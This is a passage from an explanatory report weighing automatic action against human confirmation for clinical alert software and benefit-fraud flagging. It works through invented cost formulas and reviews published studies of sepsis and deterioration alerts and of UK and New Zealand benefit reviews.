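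Automatic approval is generous only if the claimant can keep the money. Claire Hillan Sosa, a disability attorney, told Public Radio East that VA usually doesn't demand repayment when the mistake was its own. Taxpayers then bear the cost of past payments, but the survivor may still lose future ones. VA must notify her before withdrawing the benefit, and she has a limited time to request a hearing. Once a grant has been in force for ten years, VA can generally withdraw it only for fraud or because the veteran lacked qualifying service.

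Other countries divide the cost of overpayments differently. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions can recover overpaid Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, even when its own error caused the overpayment, so an approval nobody checked may leave a family in debt. Under German social law, people who have spent the money in good faith can usually keep it. Where the state can reclaim money it paid by mistake, the case for automatic approval is weaker, and a person should at least have to approve the demand for repayment.

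Agencies can also make errors when they withdraw a benefit. In August 2026, VA's Inspector General reported errors in about a third of the reductions in veterans' disability compensation that it reviewed, according to the American Legion Department of California. Its recommendations included more consistent letters about veterans' rights and stronger review of certain decisions.

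## Weighing false positives against delay

Whether a treatment or benefit decision should wait for human confirmation depends on how much harm the delay causes and how much harm the confirmation prevents. To compare the two, one can calculate the average outcome with and without confirmation. This table uses invented values for a program that flags sepsis and could start antibiotics by itself.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
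|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that an alert is right | 0.12 |
| B | Benefit of acting at once on a true alert | 20 |
| Bₜ | Benefit of acting on a true alert after the delay | 18 |
| C | Harm of acting on a false alert | 1 |
| s | Share of true alerts that the person lets through | 0.9 |
| c | Share of false alerts that the person stops | 0.7 |
| r | Cost of checking one alert | 0.05 |

If the hospital acts at once, an alert does pB − (1 − p)C of good on average. If a person checks first, a true alert helps only when the person lets it through, and a false one does harm only when the person fails to stop it. The average is then psBₜ − (1 − p)(1 − c)C − r. Confirmation is better when the second average exceeds the first, which simplifies to:

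(1 − p)cC > p(B − sBₜ) + r

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents. The right side is the cost of the check plus the benefit lost when the reviewer delays true alerts or wrongly dismisses them.

In the example, the left side is 0.88 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.616 and the right side is 0.12 × (20 − 0.9 × 18) + 0.05 = 0.506, so a person should confirm first. If the delay cuts the benefit to 15, the right side rises to 0.83 and the antibiotics should start at once. The two arrangements are equally good when the benefit after the delay is about 17, so a person should confirm first only if the delay reduces the benefit to patients with sepsis by less than about 15%.

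With a benefit of 18 after the check, wrongly dismissed true alerts add 0.24 to the loss from confirming, and delay adds 0.216. If the reviewer let through fewer than about 85% of true alerts, the hospital would do better to act on alerts at once, without confirmation. But the formula treats a dismissed true alert as a total loss, which is too pessimistic for a ward where staff would probably notice the sepsis some hours later.

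The best arrangement also depends on how often the alerts are right. With the values in the table, confirmation is best when between about 2% and 14% of alerts are right. Below 2%, the drawbacks of even checked alerts outweigh their benefits, and the hospital should switch the program off. Above 14%, the hospital should act on alerts at once. If the harm of a false alert were 5 instead of 1, as it might be for large volumes of fluid given to patients with failing kidneys, confirmation would be better than acting at once until about 47% of alerts were right.

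### Why most alerts about rare conditions are false

Bayes' rule gives the exact link between how common a condition is and p, the positive predictive value:

p = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, and the false alarm rate is the share of patients without it whom the program flags.

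The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with the record software that many American hospitals use. Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, cite an independent validation that found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Wong and colleagues published that validation in 2021, using 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, about 7%. The model flagged 843 of these stays and 6,128 of the stays without sepsis. False alerts far outnumbered true ones because stays without sepsis were 14 times as common, even though the model wrongly flagged only about one in six of them.

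Other hospitals have had different results with the same model. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull et al., 2023) reported a sensitivity of 86% and a positive predictive value of 34% at a health system in South Carolina. The health system used a lower alert threshold, and about 10% of its patients had sepsis. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, the same sensitivity and false alarm rate would have given a positive predictive value of about 24%.

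An accurate alert comes too late to help if doctors are already treating the patient. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) re-examined the Epic model at Michigan, counting only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The model scored 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the study also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model did about as well as chance. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data, so the 2021 figures are a poor guide to how it would perform in a hospital today.

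Continuous monitoring can produce even more false alerts. In *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System*, Lakshman, Gopal and Khurdi (2025) studied 905 ward patients at a hospital in Bengaluru, India, where sensors tracked heart rate, breathing, blood pressure, oxygen and temperature. Of these patients, 38 deteriorated and went to intensive care. The researchers compared the hospital's system with two simulated alternatives and counted any patient with at least one alert as flagged.

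| Method | Flagged, of 38 who deteriorated | Flagged, of 867 who did not | Share of flagged patients who deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's warning system | 37 | 664 | 5% |
| Alarm whenever a vital sign crosses a limit | 38 | 863 | 4% |
| Score from periodic checks | 18 | 162 | 10% |

The periodic score was right more often but missed more than half of the patients who deteriorated. The hospital's system may also have done better than its 5% suggests. Staff were using it at the time, so some of the 664 may have avoided intensive care because a nurse responded to an alert.

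Better software can make alerts right more often without missing many more patients. English hospitals use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which gives points for abnormal vital signs and calls for an emergency response at a total of seven. In *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative they built at their hospital in Wigan, which also uses blood tests, age, frailty and changes over the previous 12 hours. In their test, 60% of its most serious alerts were right, compared with 16% for NEWS2, and it caught a similar share of the patients who deteriorated. They tested it on past records from the same hospital, so it may do less well elsewhere. But if it performs like this on a live ward, human review would stop far fewer false alerts, and more of the alerts it delayed would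 be true.

### What a false alert costs a patient

Unnecessary antibiotics can cause allergic reactions, kidney damage and serious gut infections, and they help bacteria become resistant, which harms other patients. Unnecessary fluids can build up in the lungs. Blood tests do less damage, though they cause pain, take up nurses' time and may give a vulnerable patient an infection.

The harm of delay is easier to quantify. Seymour and colleagues studied about 49,000 patients in New York State in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (2017). Each extra hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital. About 23% of the patients died, so an hour's delay would add roughly 0.7 percentage points to the risk.

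Suppose a hospital receives 1,200 alerts and 12% are right, as in the 2021 validation. Waiting an hour to treat the 144 patients with sepsis would lead to about one more death. A reviewer who stopped 70% of the false alerts would spare about 740 people a course of antibiotics they didn't need. If the reviewer also dismissed a tenth of the true alerts, 14 patients with sepsis would wait longer, and another six hours each would lead to about 0.6 more deaths at the same rate.

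Many people would accept 740 needless courses of antibiotics to save one or two lives. But the New York study was observational, and doctors may have been slower to treat patients whose illness was harder to recognise and who were more likely to die for other reasons. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed one-hour delay. If a doctor reached the bedside in ten minutes, the delay would lead to about a sixth of a death, on average, over the 1,200 alerts. Treat-first rules offer little benefit for antibiotics in a hospital that can respond that quickly, but where doctors take several hours, delay should be a greater concern than false alerts.

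False alerts also affect later patients, because staff who hear many of them begin to ignore alarms or answer them slowly. Clinicians call this alarm fatigue. Sendelbach and Funk (2013) reported in *Alarm Fatigue* that 72% to 99% of clinical alarms were false in the research they reviewed. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a patient whose breathing is always fast because of a chronic illness. NEWS2 keeps triggering although nothing has changed, and staff lose trust in it. The extra checks at night also disturb the patient's sleep and can make them feel sicker than they are.

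Alarm fatigue weakens the case for confirmation because it makes reviewers less reliable. In the invented example, if tired reviewers let through only 80% of true alerts, the right side of the formula rises from 0.506 to 0.722 and confirmation is no longer worthwhile. Acting without confirmation doesn't avoid alarm fatigue if the action is to call people. A rapid response team that answers seven false calls for every true one may start to respond more slowly. Each false alert therefore slightly increases the danger to every later patient, and a hospital will miss this harm if it counts only what happens to the patient it flagged.

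### What a wrongful stop costs a claimant

A false positive in a benefit decision harms the claimant mainly through lost income, the debts that follow and distress. The advantage of acting at once is usually that the state stops paying someone who isn't entitled to the money.

Suppose a program flags people who receive £100 a week, and half of them are no longer entitled. Without the program, the agency would go on paying them for 20 weeks, so stopping a wrong payment immediately saves £2,000. If an official checks each match first, the check takes two weeks, which reduces the saving to £1,800, and costs £20 in staff time. The official confirms 90% of correct matches and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Confirmation then costs the agency an average of 0.5 × (2,000 − 0.9 × 1,800) + 20 = £210 per match. It also prevents a wrongful stop in 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of matches. Confirmation is therefore better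 if the harm to someone who wrongly loses the payment exceeds 210 / 0.35 = £600, or six weeks' payments.

If the agency can recover what it paid during the two weeks, the threshold falls to about £340. A month's notice, which HMRC now gives before suspending Child Benefit, costs more than a two-week check but gives the claimant time to supply facts that an official would not have.

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development wrongly suspended payments partly because staff could not process replies to the annual reviews in time. According to the ministry's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), this backlog affected 2,460 people on a main benefit, who later received an average of NZ$390 in arrears, and 11,990 people who receive help with costs such as rent, whose arrears averaged NZ$140. Some of them got their money back before the next payment was due and lost nothing.

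However, arrears are a poor measure of the harm, because they replace the missing payment but not the late fees or the interest on a loan taken out to pay the rent. Public Law Project's *Sanctionable Failures* (2025) found that winning an appeal did not make up for the extreme hardship that British claimants had already been through after losing money for breaking benefit rules. The harm also grows with time. Stevens's *Risky business* describes British claimants who went without benefit for months after the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) flagged them as a high fraud risk. Losing £100 a week for two months would exceed the £600 threshold before counting any debt or distress.

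Adding up pounds also treats the state's losses and the family's as equally serious. Money the state wrongly pays still goes to someone who can use it, while a poor family that loses £100 may go without food. A finance ministry might reasonably object that wrongful payments leave less money for people entitled to it, but the family's loss should probably still count several times as much as an equal loss to the state. This weighting would favour confirmation in more cases.

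### Being checked has a cost too

Requiring a person to make the final decision doesn't spare people the burden of being checked. In 2022, DWP began reviewing existing Universal Credit claims under its Targeted Case Review programme. Software selects claims that seem more likely to contain errors, along with some at random, and only staff can change a payment. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), an agent asks the claimant for evidence and then interviews them by telephone. Claimants who don't send the evidence within two weeks risk suspension.

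Staff had completed 1,149,940 reviews by March 2025 and found something incorrect in 243,600 of them, or 21%, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* describes the 21% as the share of reviews that find payment errors. The 21% includes claims that DWP was underpaying, so some people gained from being reviewed.

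The other 906,000 or so claimants had to show that nothing was wrong. An interview usually takes around 90 minutes, according to *Targeted Case Reviews* (Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues, 2023). At that rate, people with correct claims spent about 1.4 million hours in interviews, and more time looking for documents. Jed Meers of the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, said they also face weeks of stress and the threat of losing their income (Polish Express, *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*). The group wants DWP to explain why it has selected someone and to review nobody more than once a year. After interviewing 22 claimants who had been through a review, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson questioned whether DWP can keep the process fair on this scale (*Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, 2026).

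The reviews cost about £358 million over three years, or £311 each. DWP estimates that they will save £1,168 million, including overpayments that would otherwise have continued after March 2025, for a net saving of £810 million. On the government's accounting, the programme would be worthwhile unless each needless review harmed a claimant by about £890. Few people would put the harm of an ordinary review that high, though the harm could easily be greater for someone whose payment stops. The savings estimate depends on DWP's assumptions about how long the errors would have lasted.

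It is less clear that the selection rules find errors better than random selection would. In 2024–25, 20% of reviews found something incorrect, while DWP found errors in 24% of the random sample it checked for its annual statistics. The comparison is biased against the rules, because the random check counts any error of 10p or more while the reviews look for larger ones. Errors may also be getting rarer. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments at 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, down from 9.7% the year before. If errors become less common and the rules stay the same, a larger share of the people selected will have correct claims.

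DWP is now testing a machine-learning model to choose cases for review. Since 2022 it has used another to flag requests for advances, which are early payments to people who can't wait for their first Universal Credit payment. A flag pauses the advance until a caseworker decides, and DWP found a median delay of one day. DWP also found the model about three times better than random selection at identifying fraud risk, although it flagged older people and foreign nationals more often than the results justified. A day is a short wait for a check that can prevent fraud, but it is harder on someone who has no money for food. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest cases took.

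### When reviewers can't keep up

The formula assumes that the delay is known, but the delay depends on how many outputs are waiting. If a hospital receives 400 alerts a day and each takes six minutes to check, the checks take 40 hours of reviewers' time a day. The Bengaluru system produced an average of 15 alerts per patient in the last day before discharge or transfer, so a single ward of 27 such patients would produce about 400.

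If the hospital provides only 36 hours of review time a day, reviewers leave 40 alerts unchecked each day. After ten days, 400 are waiting, and an alert joining the back of the queue will wait more than a day. By then most of the benefit of early treatment is gone, and the hospital would have done better to act on the alert at once or not use the program.

The hospital needs more than 40 hours of reviewing time a day, because alerts don't arrive evenly. Suppose it keeps two reviewers on duty day and night, which gives it 48 hours. If alerts arrive at random and most checks are short but a few are long, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 14 minutes. If the number of alerts then rises by 15%, to 460 a day, the average wait grows to about 68 minutes, although the reviewers still have two hours a day to spare. A hospital that plans its staffing from the average workload will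 therefore underestimate the delay on a busy ward. Reviewers can check the most urgent alerts first, but this only helps if the program can identify them.

New Zealand's ministry made this kind of mistake. It expected about a third of the people who answered its annual review to report a change, but around 80% did, which alone gave staff more than twice as many changes to process as planned. Fewer people than expected used the online form, and a fault stopped some email notices from going out. Some people had their payments suspended while their replies waited, even though they had done "all the right things," according to the ministry's chief executive, Debbie Power. Staff cleared the backlog in mid-August, and the ministry assigned more people to the work.

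Hiring more reviewers can be slow and expensive. DWP's agents each completed about one case review a day in 2024–25, and the programme needed about 6,000 agents. DWP had concluded the year before that it could not recruit enough, so it hired a contractor, which had about 2,600 agents on the work by January 2025. The contractor's agents are not allowed to decide whether someone is entitled to a benefit, so they pass those cases to DWP's staff, and claimants may have to wait again.

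It is often better to reduce the number of outputs before anyone has to check them. The Bengaluru system waits to check whether an abnormal reading persists, and after a less serious alert it sends no more for three hours unless the patient gets worse. Simple limits on each vital sign would have produced 66,510 alerts in patients' last 24 hours. The system produced 13,502, about 80% fewer, and missed only one patient whom the limits would have caught.

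## What hospital alert programmes have found

Researchers have compared patients' outcomes with and without automated alerts in hundreds of thousands of hospital stays. In all the programmes described here, a clinician decided on the treatment, but the programmes differed in who had to look at an alert before help came. Some hospitals page the rapid response team directly, while others rely on bedside staff to respond. Others use remote screening, in which nurses away from the ward check each alert before passing it on.

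### Straight to the rapid response team

Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two medical wards of a British hospital before and after it automated calls to the team. Staff already calculated an early warning score from each patient's vital signs, and hospital policy required them to call a doctor and a member of the team when the score reached 6. In the year before the change, 755 patients reached that score, but the team heard about only 304 patients. The hospital then installed monitors that calculated the score and paged the ward nurses and the team with the patient's bed number and the change in score.

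Notifications to the team rose from 405 among 2,139 patients to 524 among 2,263. Deaths fell from 173 (8.1%) to 147 (6.5%), and cardiac arrests from 14 to 2.

These are large improvements, but the direct call to the team may not explain them. Doctors could also fit patients with new wireless sensors that measured breathing and oxygen every 15 minutes, and 278 patients wore at least one. Because the pages also went to ward nurses, some patients may have received help before the team arrived. More of the patients referred to the team had do-not-resuscitate orders (135, compared with 99 before), which may have reduced recorded cardiac arrests without preventing any deaths. The fall in mortality could plausibly have been anywhere from almost nothing to about three percentage points. When the researchers left out readmissions, the fall remained statistically significant on the respiratory ward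 but not on the gastroenterology ward.

Deaths may also have been falling already. *Digital innovation in healthcare* describes an analysis of 718,000 patients' records from four English hospital groups, three of which introduced a sepsis screening tool. Before any adjustment, patients' odds of dying were 5% to 12% lower after the tool was introduced. Once the researchers allowed for existing trends, the reduction was significant in only two of the three groups.

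A randomised trial of direct calls found little difference in deaths or transfers to intensive care. Kollef and colleagues (2014) studied 571 patients on general medical wards in St Louis, Missouri, whose records had triggered a deterioration alert. On some wards the alert went to the rapid response team, and on others nobody received it. In each group, about 18% of patients went to intensive care and between 7% and 8% died, though patients whose alerts reached the team left hospital about a day sooner. The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile effect on deaths, but it does not support the large improvement seen on the British wards.

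### When bedside staff answer

The best-known results for alerts that bedside clinicians confirm come from TREWS, a program that monitored 590,736 patients at five American hospitals. The study focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the program had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill they were, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were 3.3 percentage points less likely to die in hospital than the others, a relative reduction of about 19%. They also had less organ failure and shorter stays. Smith's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports that their first antibiotic order came nearly two hours sooner.

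The comparison group consisted of patients whose alerts clinicians had dismissed, confirmed late or never addressed. Patients were not assigned to it at random, so the comparison cannot establish that confirmation saved lives. In *From AUC to Action*, a letter to an emergency medicine journal, Kshatri (2026) points out that clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the patient's illness already looks like something they can act on. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* suggests that patients whose alerts were not addressed promptly may have had a small or overstretched care team, and might have done worse even without an alert.

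An invented example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis each have an alert, and confirming it does not change any patient's outcome. Half have typical signs and a 10% risk of dying, and the other half have unusual signs and a 20% risk. Staff promptly confirm 80% of alerts for patients with typical signs but only 40% for those with unusual signs.

| | Typical signs | Unusual signs | Deaths | Mortality |
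|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 400 | 200 | 80 of 600 | 13.3% |
| Not confirmed promptly | 100 | 300 | 70 of 400 | 17.5% |

Mortality is about four percentage points lower among patients with confirmed alerts, although confirmation had no effect on it. The bias can also make confirmation look harmful. If staff hurry to the sickest patients, those with confirmed alerts may die more often even when the prompt response helps them.

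The TREWS researchers adjusted for differences recorded in patients' charts, but they could not adjust for a doctor's unrecorded reasons for hesitating. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of nine studies of AI tools in live use, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) judged the TREWS analysis to be at serious risk of bias for this reason.

Even without bias, this comparison would not measure the value of a confirmation rule. Patients whose alerts were not answered promptly received no automatic treatment, so the comparison is between a prompt human response and a slow or absent one. Someone who wants the alert to summon a team automatically could cite the same result as evidence that waiting for a clinician is dangerous.

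The same problem affects a Korean study of DeepCARS, a program that predicts cardiac arrest. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, followed patients at Inha University Hospital in 2023. DeepCARS scores each ward patient from 0 to 100 based on heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature, and it issued an alert at 95. The hospital's rapid response team advised ward staff about flagged patients, but nobody had to act.

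Of 35,627 admissions, 2,906 triggered an alert. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of these cases, and 15 of those patients (1.06%) had a cardiac arrest on the ward. The other 1,497 cases included 31 arrests (2.07%). Deaths in hospital were also less common when staff had responded within 24 hours, at 1.70% compared with 2.74%.

The two groups differed before anyone responded. Patients whose alerts staff acted on were about two years younger on average and had been less ill at admission, but they were more ill when the alert came. The response team worked only from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, and many patients without a response had been admitted outside those hours, when fewer staff were available. Park and colleagues adjusted for factors including age, severity at admission and the day of the week, but could not obtain data on patients' other illnesses.

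Timing also biases the comparison, because patients had to survive until staff responded to be counted in the response group. Someone whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had reassessed them, would probably be counted as having no response. This makes a response look protective even if it has no effect. In the survival analysis, Park and colleagues started the clock at the response for one group and at the alert for the other. That choice adds to the bias and makes it hard to interpret their finding that arrests and deaths were ten times as common when staff responded after 20 to 24 hours as when they responded within four.

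Some of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS, and the team registered the study only after it had ended. Their figures are still useful for judging the alerts themselves. About 98% of the patients whose alerts drew no response had no cardiac arrest on the ward. Of the hospital's 70 ward arrests, 24 were in patients who had never triggered an alert.

A sepsis program called COMPOSER has burdened staff less. At two American emergency departments, it sent its alerts to nurses, who had to choose a response and could pass the case to a doctor. It gives no score when a patient's data differ too much from its training data. About one alert in five was right, but each nurse received fewer than two a month. Taj and colleagues report that, among 6,217 patients with sepsis, mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than the researchers' model predicted from the period before the alerts.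 Patients received antibiotics sooner only if the nurse had answered that they would tell the doctor immediately. The alert may work because of the nurse's response, or nurses may have given this answer for the patients who most obviously needed treatment.

### Nurses who check alerts from elsewhere

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, put the first human check outside the ward. Its Advance Alert Monitor calculates an hourly risk score for ward patients, and specially trained nurses review the scores remotely. If they are concerned, they contact the rapid response team at the patient's hospital. Ward staff don't see the alerts directly, so they don't have to deal with false ones.

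Escobar and colleagues reported the results in 2020. Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals at different times, so the researchers could compare patients who crossed the alert threshold at hospitals already running it with those at hospitals that had not yet started. Patients crossed the threshold in 43,949 of 548,838 hospital stays, about 8%, and the programme was running for 15,487 of those stays. After adjustment, patients in the programme were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of the alert, which the researchers calculated as three deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients.

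This comparison is more informative than the ones based on staff responses. It includes every patient who crossed the threshold, whether or not the remote nurse thought the alert was worth passing on, so the nurses' choice of patients can't have produced the difference. But hospitals that started earlier may have had better computer systems or stronger response teams. Taj and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate.

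Park and colleagues note that Kaiser also reorganised its response teams and added staff, and they doubt that other health systems, including Korea's, could afford to do the same. The Kaiser study therefore supports an alert programme backed by a good response team. It doesn't show how much the remote check contributed, since no Kaiser hospital sent the same alerts straight to the team for comparison.

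Whether a remote check is worth its delay depends partly on how early the alert comes. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, tested another deterioration score on records of about 1.8 million admissions to 21 American hospitals. At its high-risk threshold, the score flagged patients a median of five hours before they died or moved to intensive care. A ten-minute chart review by a remote nurse would use little of that time. But in about a quarter of cases the score gave practically no warning, so bedside staff need to be able to call the team without waiting for the remote nurse.

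The same study shows how much work a screening nurse could save the team. Only 14% of scores above the high-risk threshold were followed within 24 hours by a death or a transfer to intensive care, compared with 9% at the moderate-risk threshold. Some of the other patients probably needed attention anyway, or recovered because they received it. Churpek and colleagues counted every score, so a patient who stayed above the threshold all day was counted many times. Even so, a team that responded to every alert would make many visits to patients who were not about to deteriorate.

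### Randomised trials

Random allocation removes the bias in comparing answered with unanswered alerts, provided researchers count every patient in each group regardless of how staff responded. The largest such trial is SCREEN, the Saudi trial whose alert settings were described earlier. Arabi and colleagues used a stepped-wedge design, dividing the 45 wards into nine groups and switching on the alerts in one more group every two months, in random order. Both the bedside nurse and the doctor had to acknowledge each alert, but nobody had to approve it first.

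*Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (Solomon, 2024) reports on a trial of 60,055 patients, 29,442 of them on wards with visible alerts. After adjustment, patients on those wards were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. After an alert, doctors were also more likely to order intravenous fluids and a blood test for lactate, which can show that organs are short of oxygen.

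This trial is the best evidence that alerting staff to possible sepsis saves lives, but its timing and design make the result harder to interpret. It ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes that hospitals turned some of the wards over to COVID-19 patients. In a stepped-wedge trial, most patients with visible alerts come from the later months, so the researchers could separate the effect of the alerts from everything else that changed during the pandemic only by using a statistical model.

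Sepsis alerts may also cause harm. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* reports more kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis, and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics. Emergency calls for suspected cardiac arrest also increased, though this may not mean that more patients had cardiac arrests. The kidney and gut problems could be side effects of treating more people for sepsis. If so, they would be a reason not to let the program order treatment by itself.

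The other trials sent alerts to different people.

| Setting | Who received the alert | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American emergency department, 598 patients with sepsis | Doctor and pharmacist | Standard care | Median time to antibiotics 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 |
| Thai emergency department, 574 patients with sepsis | All staff, on a shared screen | Simpler rule-based alert | 68% had antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60% |
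| Taiwanese hospitals, 15,965 patients | Responsible doctor | Usual care | 3.6% died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% |

In the American trial, published in 2022, the doctor saw a flag in the patient's record that didn't interrupt other work, and the software automatically messaged a pharmacist without anyone having to confirm sepsis first. The alert took effect at once by bringing in a second professional, but a clinician still decided whether to treat. Patients who had the alerts spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for those who didn't. Taj and colleagues judged the trial to be at low risk of bias. The flag and the message were used together, so the trial can't show whether the pharmacist or the flag made the difference.

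The Thai trial, published in 2024, compared two kinds of alert, so its results show more about the value of a better program than about the value of alerting staff. The median wait for antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46, though the share of patients treated within three hours rose from 89% to 94.5%. The researchers randomised shifts rather than patients, and staff knew which alert they were using. The two groups also ended up noticeably unequal in size, which gave Taj and colleagues some concerns about bias.

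The Taiwanese program analysed patients' electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the doctor if a patient seemed likely to die. In the trial, which Lin and colleagues published in 2024, the risk of death among patients with high-risk recordings was 31% lower when the doctor received the warning. The concentration of the benefit in this group seems to be a point in the trial's favour, although Taj and colleagues treat it as a weakness. Lin and colleagues had planned this analysis in advance, and a warning can hardly help patients whose doctors never receive one.

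*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two later trials of deterioration programs that had different results. In the CoMET trial, published in 2026, staff could see each patient's predicted risk on a display, but outcomes did not improve. In the CONCERN trial, published in 2025, the risk of death was about a third lower for patients on units that used the program. Unplanned transfers to intensive care became more common, perhaps because staff recognised more patients who needed them. CONCERN uses nurses' records and treats signs such as extra checks on a patient as evidence that the nurse is worried, so a human judgement contributes to the alert before anyone has to respond to it.

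Kim and colleagues caution that researchers ran both trials largely in the hospitals where they had developed the programs, which may do worse elsewhere. The programs also used different information, so the difference in results can't be attributed to how staff received the alerts. Still, the CoMET result fits with other failures of alerts that no particular person has to act on. Park and colleagues cite an American programme that automated an early warning score and produced so many alerts that neither deaths nor intensive care transfers fell. Staff at one health system did not acknowledge most of Epic's sepsis alerts.

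In a 2025 trial in Taiwan, Tsai and colleagues alerted doctors who were not heart specialists when a patient's electrocardiogram suggested a weakly pumping heart, which an ultrasound scan could then confirm or rule out. The alerts did not lead to more scans overall, but 34% of scans found the condition, compared with 20% without alerts. More high-risk patients also saw a heart specialist. Deaths within 30 days did not change. The researchers altered the main outcome after registering the trial, so Taj and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high.

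### Antibiotics and false calls

The trials provide much more evidence about patients who had sepsis than about patients who were flagged without having it. The American and Thai emergency-department trials measured how soon patients with sepsis received antibiotics. A programme could shorten that time by prompting doctors to give antibiotics to almost everyone, and the result would not include the harm to people without sepsis. Neither trial shows any sign of this, but the published comparisons can't rule it out.

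Results from the British wards give a rough idea of the possible increase in antibiotic treatment. Patients received antibiotics after 47% of notifications before the change and 61% after it. Notifications also became more frequent, so the number that led to antibiotics rose from about 9 to 14 per 100 patients admitted. Severe sepsis that began on the wards fell from 21 cases to one, so some of the extra treatment may have prevented serious illness. Subbe and colleagues did not report how many of the patients given antibiotics had a bacterial infection.

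TREWS produced alerts for nearly 32,000 patients, and clinicians reviewed roughly 18,000 of these alerts without confirming sepsis. If TREWS had ordered antibiotics automatically, many of these patients would have received them without a clinician's agreement. Some of them may have had sepsis that the clinicians missed, but this is still a strong reason to have a person confirm a sepsis alert before antibiotics are given.

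Kshatri makes a similar point about emergency departments, where most flagged patients may not have sepsis. He wants hospitals to track antibiotic use and false alerts as well as time to treatment, because earlier antibiotics don't help patients who have no infection. Most studies measure the benefit of acting on true alerts but not the harm of acting on false ones, so they tend to favour acting quickly.

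### Automatic or confirmed calls to the team

None of these studies randomly assigned patients or wards to have the rapid response team called automatically or only after a person confirmed the call. The Kaiser programme, which used remote screening, and the British wards, which used direct paging, both did well, but they differed in software, patients and staffing, and neither was a randomised trial.

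Two trials at the same St Louis hospital come closest to comparing alerts sent to a nurse with alerts sent straight to the response team. Bailey and colleagues published a trial in which alerts went to a senior nurse on the ward, and a year later Kollef and colleagues published one in which similar alerts went to the team. Neither trial found fewer deaths or fewer transfers to intensive care. They give no reason to think that alerting the team directly saves more lives, though separate trials with different patients are weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

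The choice of arrangement may matter less if the response team itself makes little difference. Kim and colleagues cite a Cochrane review, which concluded that conventional early warning scores and response teams may have little or no effect on cardiac arrests and deaths in hospital. This may be partly because conventional scores miss many patients who need the team and trigger calls for many who don't. If so, a more accurate program could improve results under either arrangement.

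A direct call to the team still leads to an examination before treatment, so a false alarm does the patient little harm. A hospital with enough staff can therefore reasonably page the team automatically for the highest scores. A hospital with a small team benefits more from having a nurse screen alerts first, as long as someone is on duty to do this at night.

Kim and colleagues published the protocol for VITAL-MD, a trial of DeepCARS, in October 2026. Some of them work for VUNO, as did some of the researchers on the earlier Korean study. Four Korean hospitals switched from conventional scores to DeepCARS in random order between April 2025 and March 2026, and the researchers expect the first results in 2027. Staff don't have to respond to the alerts. The main analysis will compare flagged patients before and after the switch, whether or not staff responded, which avoids the main bias in the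 2023 study. VUNO provides the database, but its staff can't see patients' outcomes until the researchers have locked the data, and outside statisticians will do the analysis.

The trial may still not give a clear answer. Its planned size is based on the assumption that 6.7% of flagged patients would have a cardiac arrest on the ward without the program. In the 2023 study, only about 2% of flagged patients did, even among those whose alerts staff did not respond to. If arrests are that rare again, the trial could easily miss a real benefit. The protocol also limits the trial to hospitals that had not used DeepCARS, yet one of the four is Inha, where the 2023 study took place. Staff there had already learned to respond to the program's alerts, which could make the difference between the two periods look smaller.

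VITAL-MD will test whether a better alert helps when staff are free to ignore it. To find out whether someone should confirm an alert before the team comes, a hospital system would have to use the same program and team on all its wards, and randomly assign each ward either to page the team directly or to send the alert to a nurse first. The researchers would need to count deaths, unnecessary visits and antibiotics among all patients, including those the program never flagged.

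## Errors in the records behind an alert or decision

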